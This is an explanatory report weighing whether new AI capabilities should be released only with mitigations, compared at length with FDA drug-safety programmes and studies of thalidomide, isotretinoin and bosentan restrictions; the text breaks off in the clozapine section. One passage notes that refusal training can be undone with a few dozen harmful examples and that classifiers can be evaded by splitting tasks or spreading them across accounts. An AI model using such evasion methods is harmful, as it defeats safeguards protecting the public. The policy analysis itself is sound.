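# Should mitigations be required to ship together with new AI capabilities?

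## What would it mean to require mitigations with a new AI capability?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Occasionally, a new one can do something dangerous that earlier models did badly or could not do, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. The developer could release such a model before protections are in place. A pairing requirement would prevent this by allowing the release of a new capability only together with specified mitigations, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe.

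The question arises because the people who develop new AI capabilities and the people who protect against them are different and work at different speeds. Software security is the clearest case so far. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company decided against a general release and instead gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems first.

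Repair has been the slow part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) says that by late May the company had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Patching such a flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow the pace of its reports. On 2 November, Anthropic's running count listed 5,087 flaws of all severities across 680 projects, and the company knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The true share is probably higher, since Anthropic does not hear of every patch and maintainers have had little time to fix the most recently reported flaws. Attackers, meanwhile, have sped up. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours, a job that used to take weeks.

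Protections can also lag behind capabilities even when nobody is slow. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection, so a developer may learn of one, and be able to start work on the protection, only after training or releasing the model. They therefore define frontier models by the dangers a model could pose, whether or not anyone has yet shown that it does.

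### Capability, mitigation, release

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone designed the model to do it. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which is also what customers want from it. A developer therefore cannot simply remove such a capability and sell the model without it.

Mitigations can act in several places. A developer can train the model on examples of refusal so that it declines, for instance, to help with a nerve agent. Developers can also limit who can use a capability. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three access tiers with fewer of the usual blocks on cyber work. Monitoring typically uses a classifier, a second program that reads prompts and answers and stops the dangerous ones. Outside the AI companies, firms that make DNA to order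 can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps no matter which model the customer used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes all of these mitigations and acknowledges their weaknesses. A few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo refusal training, and users can get past some classifiers by splitting a task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

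Who can carry out a mitigation matters a good deal when drafting a rule. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change a capability or its spread from adaptation, which takes both as given and changes the surroundings. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage if it succeeds. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company, but not the model's developer, can make staff contact details hard to find, train people to recognise the emails, and plant misleading documents on the company's servers so that stolen files are worth less.

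A developer can release a model to different degrees. In internal use, only the developer's own staff and automated agents work with the model. In staged access, selected users such as security teams get it first, and others get it later or never. With public access, anyone can use the model, but it still runs on servers where the developer can monitor, change or withdraw it. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's parameters, and the developer cannot recall them.

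Internal use can count as release because one of the dangers that Forum members plan for, a model that carries out AI research by itself or improves itself, can arise without any outside customer. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor and then, for a fixed period, use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might later rise to ninety.

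At the other end, open weights make most of a developer's mitigations ineffective. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams who hold the weights can remove many safeguards cheaply. Staged access can also become open access. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request, so a rule that allows staged access also has to cover the security of the weights.

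### Four versions of the requirement

People who want safeguards to come "with" a release may have any of four rules in mind:

1. A publication rule, under which the developer publishes a plan at release that names its mitigations.
2. A working-safeguards rule, under which the mitigations must be in place and effective on the day of release.
3. A follow-up rule, under which the developer must show after release, from real use, that they work.
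4. An outside-defence rule, under which the people who would bear the harm get time and means to prepare before release.

An argument for one of these rules often doesn't support another. In April 2026, Anthropic was doing roughly what an outside-defence rule would require, but it lacked the safeguards that a working-safeguards rule would require for public access. Another company could publish an admirable plan and meet neither rule.

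The publication rule is the easiest to meet. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework, a policy that specifies which capabilities call for which mitigations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish one, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines the choices the state faces in putting that law into practice. However, a developer can comply with a publication rule by publishing a weak plan and following it.

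A rule that requires working safeguards has to define what counts as working. That takes at least two measurements, one of what the model can do with its safeguards off and one of what determined testers can still get out of it with them on. The second measurement matters far more than it used to. Developers once said that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have since conceded that their strongest models might have them. They now justify release by pointing to classifiers that block harmful answers and security that prevents theft of the weights, but the same analysis finds the security claims either dubious or missing.

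Recent American practice suggests how this rule would work without an agreed standard. In the early summer of 2026, the US government made Anthropic pull the latest version of Mythos and delayed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Both companies' models later returned to the market. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers who haven't seen a standard cannot work towards it, and outsiders cannot check whether the government applied one.

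The follow-up rule draws on what a very large number of users do with a model over months, which no test before release can show. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards whenever there is significant new information, partly because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. On its own, though, this rule lets the first harm happen. It also depends on the developer still being able to change or withdraw the model, so it does little for models released with open weights.

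Unlike the other rules, the outside-defence rule still helps when the attack comes through another company's model that has no safeguards. But it is hard to decide how long a release should wait. If Anthropic had needed a patch for every flaw it reported, any one of 680 projects could have blocked the release, and most of those flaws would still have been open in November. A fixed head start prevents projects from blocking a release but may be too short. The voluntary American scheme gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls that a tight window for testers and developers to agree on the vulnerabilities and how to fix them, since the fixes then take time to roll out.

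### Bans, liability and disclosure

Unlike a ban, which applies however good the protection becomes, a pairing requirement lets a developer release a capability once the required protection is ready. This gives the developer a commercial reason to build the protection. In practice, the two can have much the same effect. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. A strict rule requiring working safeguards would therefore have kept every such model from the public at that date, as a ban would. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright.

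Liability makes a company pay after someone has been harmed, though the threat of a later penalty can also deter harm beforehand. Bernardi and colleagues make this point about people who misuse AI, and the same reasoning should hold for a developer that expects to be sued. But no company can pay for damage larger than its assets, so the threat stops growing at about the point where the danger is worst. Courts also need some idea of what adequate care would have been. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that without common standards courts face greater uncertainty in deciding who is liable. A pairing requirement could complement liability by supplying such a standard.

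Disclosure alone requires a developer to report facts, such as test results or incidents, but doesn't change who decides on release. It overlaps with the publication rule, but a published plan also commits the developer to future conduct that others can check. Disclosure is most useful to people who can act on what they learn. A hospital that loses its patient records to an attacker using a capable model never chose that model, and reading the developer's test results would not have given it any say in the release.

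### Why drugs, and what the answer depends on

Drug regulation is the usual model because regulators routinely approve products known to be dangerous, on conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the maker to run a safety programme beyond the label, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), and every applicant for a new medicine in the European Union submits a risk management plan. Approval means that the regulator judges the benefits to outweigh the risks on the terms it has set, not that the drug is harmless, and plenty of approved drugs can kill. Much of the public talk about an "FDA for AI" leaves out these conditions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, wants an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, spoke in May 2026 of releasing models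 once they were "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute had already asked what oversight of foundation models, the broader class that includes frontier models, could learn from the FDA.

Whether AI should follow depends on whether these conditions have reduced harm from drugs, and on whether AI resembles drugs in the ways that made the conditions workable. A regulator can count certified prescribers and completed forms for years without learning whether fewer patients were harmed. A pharmacist can also withhold a dangerous drug from a patient, but no one has a similar role once a user has downloaded a model, and some users will try to break its safeguards.

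Requiring mitigations can also delay new capabilities. Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, said in July 2026 that a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of AI progress, PYMNTS reported. President Trump's June executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and the Brennan Center adds that Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review because it might stifle innovation. Delay can be unsafe as well as expensive. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and a rule that kept the model from everyone would have left those in place. Staged access avoids much of that loss but does not restrain competitors. Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview,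 and a delay that binds only one developer protects the public only until a less careful one catches up.

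## How does drug regulation attach safety measures to an approval?

A company must test a new medicine on people before selling it, but these trials are better at showing that a drug works than at finding all the harm it can do. If a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000 and a company tests it on 3,000 volunteers, the chance that none of them suffers it is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if no case appears among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is one in 1,000 for a trial of this size. If a million people then took the drug, it could harm up to a thousand of them even though no case appeared in the trial.

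Most trials are also too short to catch harms that build up over years, and their participants differ from the patients who later take the drug. The main trial of iberdomide, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma that the FDA approved in August 2026, excluded people whose cancer had resisted either of two standard treatments, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). American doctors may also prescribe a drug for conditions that nobody assessed when the FDA approved it. This off-label use can exceed the approved use. For example, the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, but doctors went on to prescribe it mostly for cancer.

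### Vioxx and the 2007 Act

Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people, so no single case looked suspicious. A large Merck trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The FDA could request a warning on the label but not order one, and it negotiated with Merck until April 2002. Another trial tested whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo, and the difference appeared only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck then withdrew the drug in September 2004, after roughly 20 million Americans had taken it.

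Before Congress made drug safety programmes enforceable, the FDA restricted a few dangerous drugs inconsistently. For some it used a 1992 rule on accelerated approvals that allowed limits on distribution, and for others it relied on what the company would agree to. Its 2005 guidance on "risk minimization action plans" was not binding. When the law changed, the FDA identified sixteen drugs whose existing restrictions were strict enough to carry over into the new system.

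That system came with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* recounts that Congress passed the Act after a series of widely reported deaths from approved drugs. The Act gave the FDA power to require a REMS, safety studies after approval and label changes. It also required the agency to build a surveillance system to look for harm in medical records without waiting for someone to report it.

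### What a REMS contains

The FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) if it decides one is needed to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section lists what the agency must consider: how many people are likely to use the drug, how serious their disease is, how much the drug should help, how long treatment lasts, how serious the side effects are and how often the same events would happen without the drug, and whether the active ingredient is new. A cancer drug can therefore carry a risk that the FDA would not accept in a sleeping pill. *Don't sell out safety* describes REMS as a way for the FDA to approve drugs it would otherwise have to refuse on safety grounds.

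Once the FDA decides that a drug needs a REMS, the company drafts one and the agency reviews it. The FDA can also require a REMS for a drug already on the market if new safety information emerges, and the company then normally has 120 days to submit a proposal.

Every REMS for a brand-name drug has a timetable for assessing whether the REMS works. The other components depend on the risk. A medication guide, which the pharmacy hands out with the drug, tells patients about the danger in plain language. Under a communication plan, the company informs doctors by letter or through their professional societies. For drugs that people may overdose on or abuse, the FDA can require special packaging or a safe means of disposal.

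The elements to assure safe use go further, because they control who gets the drug and under what conditions. The FDA may impose them only if it could not otherwise approve the drug or leave it on the market. The law lists six elements, and a programme may combine several. The examples below come from *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* (Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato, 2021), which examined 23 programmes approved between 2014 and 2018.

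| Element | A drug whose programme included it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training or certification of prescribers | Alosetron, for severe irritable bowel syndrome | Bowel damage from lack of blood |
| Certification of pharmacies and others who dispense | Sublocade, an injection for opioid addiction | Patients injecting it into a vein |
| Dispensing only in certain settings | Dsuvia, a strong opioid painkiller | Slowed breathing after accidental exposure |
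| Proof of safe conditions before dispensing | Clozapine, for schizophrenia | Loss of infection-fighting white blood cells |
| Monitoring of each patient | Vigabatrin, for epilepsy | Loss of vision |
| Enrolment of each patient in a registry | Tegsedi, for a rare nerve disease | Bleeding and kidney inflammation |

The statute also limits how strict these elements can be. They must be proportionate to a specific risk named on the label and must not unduly burden access, especially for people who are seriously ill or live far from care. As far as practicable, they should match the elements for similar drugs and work with the systems pharmacies already use. Within 30 days of imposing an element, the FDA must publish an explanation of how it will reduce the risk. A company may not use the elements to keep generic competitors out. Generic makers either share the original company's system or run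 a comparable one that is equally safe.

The company runs the programme, although doctors and pharmacists do most of the daily work. The FDA does not regulate medical practice, but it controls whether the company may sell the drug, and the company controls who receives it. A doctor who refuses to become certified breaks no law but cannot prescribe the drug. The company also does much of the enforcement. In a 2026 letter about lenalidomide, a relative of thalidomide, the FDA recommended that the manufacturer submit its plans for auditing participants and dealing with noncompliance.

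Huynh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of drugs and biologics approved in 2014–2018 were approved on condition of a REMS. The FDA has approved more than 300 REMS programmes since 2008, according to its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard*, but has ended most of them. Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato (2025), in *REMS Logic Model*, counted 73 active programmes on 15 January 2025, of which 69 included elements to assure safe use, the strictest form of REMS.

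### One thalidomide prescription

The programme for thalidomide, which is older than the 2007 Act, shows how the elements work together. Companies outside the United States sold thalidomide as a sedative from the 1950s until the early 1960s, when doctors linked it to severe birth defects. It did not reach the American market until July 1998, as a treatment for painful skin lesions in people with leprosy. In controlled trials, at least 70% of patients improved on it, compared with about 25% on placebo. The manufacturer, Celgene, could sell it only through the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety, which FDA (1998) described when it announced the approval.

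A woman with such lesions who could become pregnant needs a prescription from a doctor registered with the programme. She must also register, agree to take part in surveys, and use two reliable forms of contraception at the same time. She takes a pregnancy test within the 24 hours before her first dose, and the doctor reports the result in writing. The pharmacy, which Celgene also required to register, fills the prescription only if it has a report of a negative test.

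A woman could receive no more than one month's supply at a time. She took a pregnancy test every week for the first month, and after that every month, or every two weeks if her cycle was irregular. Men also had to register and were warned to use condoms, because nobody knew whether semen carried the drug.

A patient with a year's worth of tablets could ignore every test after the first, but the small supply makes later tests hard to skip because it soon runs out. However, a test detects a pregnancy only after it has begun, so prevention between tests depends on contraception, which neither the doctor nor the pharmacist can observe.

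### Changing or ending a programme

The company must assess a REMS within 18 months of its approval, by the end of the third year, and in the seventh year. Each assessment must address how far the programme is meeting each of its goals. The FDA may waive assessments after three years if it finds that the company has identified the serious risks and is managing them adequately. The company can propose a change at any time, and the FDA can demand one, either to make the drug safer or to reduce the burden on the health system. A company can dispute the details of an existing programme before a board of federal scientists and clinicians, but the board cannot review the FDA's decision to require a REMS.

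In November 2026, the FDA told the makers of three related drugs, thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, to ease the drugs' safety programmes. Some patients will be able to test for pregnancy at home. The revised programmes will drop the survey before treatment, and also the six-monthly survey for women who cannot become pregnant. The frequency of testing will stay the same, and the pharmacy will still need a confirmed negative result before it dispenses the drug. OncLive notes that the old rules apply until the FDA approves the revised programmes.

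Changing a drug's safety programme can take years. In November 2023 the FDA asked for changes to the programme for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. The FDA (2026) approved them on 9 February 2026, to take effect in August. It then delayed them until 15 November so that the companies could test their computer system, according to FDA's *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026). In the meantime, the agency chose not to enforce some of the pregnancy-testing rules.

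A programme can also become unnecessary as medical practice improves. Clozapine can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, and since 1989 American pharmacies had dispensed it only to patients with recent blood counts. Toyserkani and colleagues report that when the FDA reviewed the programme in 2024, its outside advisers largely agreed that doctors no longer needed it to manage the risk. According to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*, the advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the programme, partly because delays had interrupted treatment and worsened patients' symptoms. The FDA stopped expecting participation in February 2025.

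Four months later, the FDA ended the safety programmes (REMS) for six CAR-T therapies, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Hospitals no longer have to keep an antidote to the main side effect on site for immediate use. The label still carries advice, but patients now need to stay near a healthcare facility for two weeks, instead of near the treatment centre for four, according to RAPS's *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR T therapies*.

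### The European Union plans for every medicine

In the European Union, every application for a new medicine includes a risk management plan, however safe the medicine appears, whereas the FDA asks for a REMS only when it sees a need (Umaru, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2026, in *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation*). The plan first lists the safety concerns: important known risks, important suspected risks, and missing information, such as the effects on pregnant women if the trials excluded them. It then sets out how the company will learn more about each concern (the pharmacovigilance plan) and what measures will minimise the risks.

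Most medicines need only routine measures: the prescribing information for doctors, the leaflet in the box, the warnings on the packaging, the pack size, and whether a patient needs a prescription. A small pack, for example, limits harm by holding fewer tablets to overdose on. If routine measures are not enough, the company adds others. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) covers educational tools, such as checklists for doctors and cards for patients to carry, and supply controls, such as accredited treatment centres. The supply controls resemble the American elements to assure safe use. National authorities oversee how companies introduce these additional measures in each country, because health systems differ.

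Since July 2012, EU law has required companies to monitor the results of their risk minimisation measures. The EMA guideline distinguishes between evidence that doctors received and understood the material, evidence that they changed what they did, and evidence that fewer patients were harmed. Reducing harm is the purpose of the measure, but it is also the hardest result to show, because a rare harm may become rarer for many other reasons.

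A plan for every medicine records what is still unknown at approval, whereas the FDA normally requires a REMS because of a risk it already considers serious. But a universal plan can become a formality if the regulator does not disclose its contents. Companies in Canada submit such plans voluntarily, and nearly all new drugs have one, but *Risk management plans and drug safety in Canada* found that in 79% of cases the regulator published only that it had reviewed the plan and found it acceptable.

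### Studies after approval

Restrictions on use do little about an unconfirmed danger, but the FDA can also impose a postmarketing requirement, a study that the company must carry out by law. The 2007 Act allows this to assess a known serious risk, investigate signs of one, or look for an unexpected risk that the available data suggest. The FDA can order an observational study, which follows people in ordinary care, only if existing reports and surveillance would not be enough. It can order a clinical trial, in which researchers assign the treatment, only if an observational study would not be enough either. The company agrees on a timetable with the agency and reports its progress every year. A postmarketing commitment is a study that the company promises to do without being ordered to, and breaking that promise does not carry the same penalties.

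The FDA can also grant accelerated approval before a trial has confirmed that a drug helps patients. For a serious disease, it can rely on a surrogate, an early measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company must then usually confirm the benefit in a further trial. The cancer drug iberdomide went to market on this basis in August 2026. In 41% of patients who took it with two other drugs, the cancer responded completely and a sensitive test found no remaining cancer cells, compared with 21% in the comparison group. Continued approval could depend on ongoing studies, according to the drug reference service epocrates. In October, the same trial showed that patients on the new combination went a median of 42 months before their disease progressed or they died, compared with 20 months in the other group (McCormick, 2026, *Iberdomide Regimen Cuts RRMM Progression Risk by 51%,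 Trial Finds*).

Iberdomide also has a REMS, which requires pregnancy tests because the drug can harm a fetus. The trial result strengthens the case that the drug helps, but it doesn't make the drug safe in pregnancy, so the tests continue.

Confirmatory trials used to be easy to put off because a company could start one after approval, when it was already earning money from the drug and patients had less reason to join a trial that might assign them to something else. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and required it to set conditions for the trial by the date of approval. Companies now report their progress about every six months, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

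### Reports and medical records

Regulators also need to hear about harms that no study was looking for. The oldest method is the spontaneous report, in which a patient or doctor who suspects that a drug caused harm tells the company or the FDA. Companies must pass on serious and unexpected events within 15 days of learning about them and may report others quarterly or annually, according to *Discrepancies in regulations in post-marketing safety surveillance of drug-device combination products*. Nobody has to prove that the drug was the cause. The U.S. Code defines an adverse drug experience as any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", including overdose, abuse and the drug's failure to work as expected.

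FDA staff search these reports for patterns and publish a list of possible risks every quarter (*New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, 2026). The FDA is still examining the drugs on this list and may conclude that a drug did not cause the reported harm. Spontaneous reports work best when the harm is rare and striking, as thalidomide's birth defects were, and are poor at revealing a rise in a common condition. Vioxx, for example, raised the risk of heart attacks, but few doctors would suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient had one. Many doctors never report, and the database does not record how many people took a drug without harm, so the FDA cannot calculate a rate from reports alone.

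Sentinel, the surveillance system that grew out of the 2007 Act, fills part of this gap. Congress set a target of access to data on 100 million patients by July 2012. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the same query from the FDA on them, and return summary results. The FDA can then compare, for example, heart attacks among people who started one painkiller with those among similar people who started another. Because the records also cover users who came to no harm, the FDA can calculate actual rates. Sentinel still depends on what doctors and insurers record, and people who receive different drugs may differ in ways that the records do not show. It is also slow to detect problems with a new drug, because enough people must take the drug before the FDA can make a meaningful comparison.

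### Penalties

Before approval, the FDA has leverage because the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars the sale of a new drug without an approval in effect. After approval, a company that violates its REMS or fails to carry out a required study risks having its drug classed as misbranded, which allows the government to seize stock or seek a court order. The 2007 Act added fines of up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding. If a violation continues after the FDA gives written notice, the fine can double every 30 days, up to $1 million for any 30-day period and $10 million in all. Merck sold about $2.5 billion of Vioxx in 2003, so the $10 million maximum would have equalled roughly a day and a half of the drug's sales. The European Union can fine the holder of an EU-wide authorisation up to 5% of its annual turnover in the Union, so the maximum fine grows with the size of the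 business.

The FDA can also withdraw its approval, which threatens a company far more than a fine does. But withdrawal takes the drug away from patients who benefit from it, including those with no other treatment.

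## Have restrictions on dangerous drugs prevented the harm they target?

Restrictions have probably prevented harm from some drugs, but the evidence is thinner than the strictness of the programmes might suggest. Researchers can't test a restriction the way a company tests a drug. Once doctors knew that thalidomide damages a fetus, for example, no researcher could ethically give it to some women with pregnancy tests and to others without. Researchers have instead used the programmes' own registries, comparisons between one programme and its successor, and insurance claims, which are the bills that clinics and pharmacies send to insurers. A claim can show that a patient had a blood test, but not whether the doctor read the result or whether the test prevented an injury.

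### Thalidomide and its relatives

Thalidomide is the best case for restrictions. *Thalidomide use in the US* (Uhl et al., 2006) reviewed the records of about 124,000 patients who registered with the programme between September 1998 and the end of 2004. About 6,000 were women who could become pregnant, and one of them was pregnant while taking the drug. Her first test was negative, but a later one was positive, and she stopped treatment and miscarried. Two other women turned out to have been pregnant before they received thalidomide.

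One pregnancy among 6,000 women is about 0.2 per 1,000, and allowing for chance, the true rate was probably below 1 per 1,000. But the study had no comparison group, and these women were not typical for their age. From mid-2001, more than 88% of thalidomide use was for cancer, and women being treated for cancer have fewer pregnancies even without a safety programme.

Of the 72 women who tested positive, 69 were not pregnant. When thousands of women are tested every month and almost none of them is pregnant, most positive results will be false even if the test is very accurate. Each false positive can delay cancer treatment until a second test shows that the woman is not pregnant.

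Lenalidomide, approved in 2006, soon overtook thalidomide. In a study by the manufacturer of both drugs, 96% of patients said they followed the birth control rules and 98% understood the risk to a fetus, according to Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Patient and Caregiver Experiences*. These results are self-reported, and any patients who thought their next prescription depended on their answers had a reason to give the expected ones.

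Insurance claims suggest poorer adherence to the pregnancy-testing rules. Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Use and Evidence of Adherence*, searched three American claims databases for women who could become pregnant and had started thalidomide, lenalidomide or pomalidomide. They found 1,920, about 3% of everyone who started one of the drugs. The programmes require two pregnancy tests before treatment, and 12% of the women had claims for both. Of the women followed for long enough, 9% had claims for the four weekly tests due in the first month. Among women who got a refill, 52% had a claim for a test within seven days of the refill.

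Clinics may have done many tests without billing an insurer, and some women the researchers counted as able to conceive may have been past menopause or had surgery that ruled out pregnancy. Mahesri and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, call for more research into how many tests patients actually missed. If pharmacies did dispense the drugs to many patients without tests, then the near absence of pregnancies in the thalidomide registry is due more to age, illness and contraception than to the pharmacy's check.

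### Isotretinoin

The acne drug isotretinoin poses the same kind of danger, and its American programme, iPLEDGE, has a similar check. A woman must test negative for pregnancy every month and confirm that she is using two forms of contraception or abstaining from sex, and the pharmacist must get the programme's authorisation each time before dispensing the drug. But isotretinoin's patients are very different, as most are young and healthy. Well over 100,000 women a year took the drug in iPLEDGE's early years.

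*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) followed 8,344 women in the Kaiser Permanente health system in California between March 2004 and February 2008. Halfway through that period, iPLEDGE replaced an earlier programme, SMART. Under SMART, doctors put a sticker on the prescription to show that the patient had tested negative for pregnancy. iPLEDGE used a central computer system instead. The researchers confirmed each pregnancy from medical charts, so their counts are more reliable than those based on insurance claims or voluntary reports.

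The study found 29 pregnancies exposed to the drug in 9,912 courses of treatment. The rate was 3.11 per 1,000 courses under SMART and 2.67 under iPLEDGE. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the hazard ratio was 0.76, meaning the risk at any point in treatment was 24% lower under iPLEDGE than under SMART. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.61, so the data are consistent with anything from a 64% reduction in risk to a 61% increase.

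The interval is wide because pregnancies were rare. The two rates imply 18 under SMART and 11 under iPLEDGE, and a handful more or fewer in either group would have changed the result. A study would need about 15,000 courses under each programme to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the rate. Shin and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of a significant improvement, which does not mean that iPLEDGE made no difference. Their figures also imply that the number of courses fell by more than a quarter after iPLEDGE replaced SMART. A restriction can reduce harm by deterring people from taking the drug, but then some patients who would have used it safely go without it.

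SMART was the only practical comparison because the FDA had already required a series of programmes for isotretinoin, and by 2004 no group of American women was taking it under ordinary prescribing rules. The Kaiser study therefore measured only what the extra strictness of iPLEDGE added. The benefit of having any programme at all could be much larger. In the late 2000s about 100 in every 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44 became pregnant each year, or roughly 40 per 1,000 over a five-month course of treatment. The Kaiser rate was less than a tenth of that. Some of the gap must come from the women's own caution, since women who hear that a drug causes severe birth defects have good reason to avoid pregnancy while taking it.

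National reports cover far more women but are harder to interpret. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston counted 6,740 pregnancies reported to the FDA among isotretinoin users from 1997 to 2017. The number peaked at 768 in 2006, iPLEDGE's first year, and ranged from 218 to 310 a year after 2011, according to The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds high-risk pregnancies persist despite screening*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that pregnancies fell from 0.65% of women on the drug in 2006 to 0.33% in 2009. An earlier study had put the rate under SMART at 0.29%.

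The doubling in those percentages is more likely to reflect better counting than a real rise in risk, because iPLEDGE collected a test result from every woman every month and so would have uncovered pregnancies that otherwise went unreported. iPLEDGE may not have caused the later fall to the original level either, since teenage pregnancy was declining across the country and more women were using long-acting contraception. An editorial on the study, summarised in NHS's *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy*, concluded that the reports could not settle whether iPLEDGE worked but did show that an unacceptable number of fetuses were still being exposed.

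Women in other countries have also become pregnant during treatment despite restrictions. Under Canada's voluntary programme, 3.1 to 6.2 of every 1,000 women did so, depending on how researchers defined a pregnancy. According to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, no more than a third of the women were taking oral contraceptives, though some will have used other methods. The low end of the Canadian range is close to the American figures, but the comparison is loose because the studies counted pregnancies differently. The European Union tightened its measures for isotretinoin and related drugs in 2018. *Impact of the 2018 revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme* found little change afterwards in Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands or Spain, and doctors there still prescribed the drugs to some women who were already pregnant.

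### Bosentan

Bosentan treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs and can damage the liver. Its safety programme called for a liver test before treatment and every month during it, so that doctors could stop the drug before the damage became serious. Blanchette, Nunes and colleagues looked for those tests in the insurance claims of 742 patients who started bosentan between 2001 and 2013 (*Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements*, 2015). About 70% had a claim for a test before the first dispensing. Over the whole course of treatment, 29% of patients were tested before fewer than half of their dispensings.

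The programme relied on the doctor to attest to the first test and the patient to attest to the monthly ones, so a pharmacy could send out the drug without anyone having seen a result. A 2006 letter reminding doctors about the tests had no visible effect on how many they ordered. The FDA tightened the programme in October 2012, but the study ended five months later, too soon to judge the change.

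As with thalidomide, the claims probably miss some tests, such as those done at free clinics or paid for by the manufacturer. The figure was even lower in a second database, with tests before about half of dispensings, or 62% if the researchers assumed that every hospital stay included one. The study also did not examine whether the tests protected patients' livers. Three of the 742 patients had a diagnosis of acute liver failure during treatment, far too few to compare patients who had their tests with those who did not.

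### Clozapine

Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. The programme restricting its use guarded against severe neutropenia, a loss of white blood cells called neutrophils that can make an ordinary infection fatal. When the FDA approved the drug in 1989, the label put the risk at about 1.3% in the first year of treatment. Doctors around the world had reported 112 cases by the end of 1986, and 35% of those patients died.

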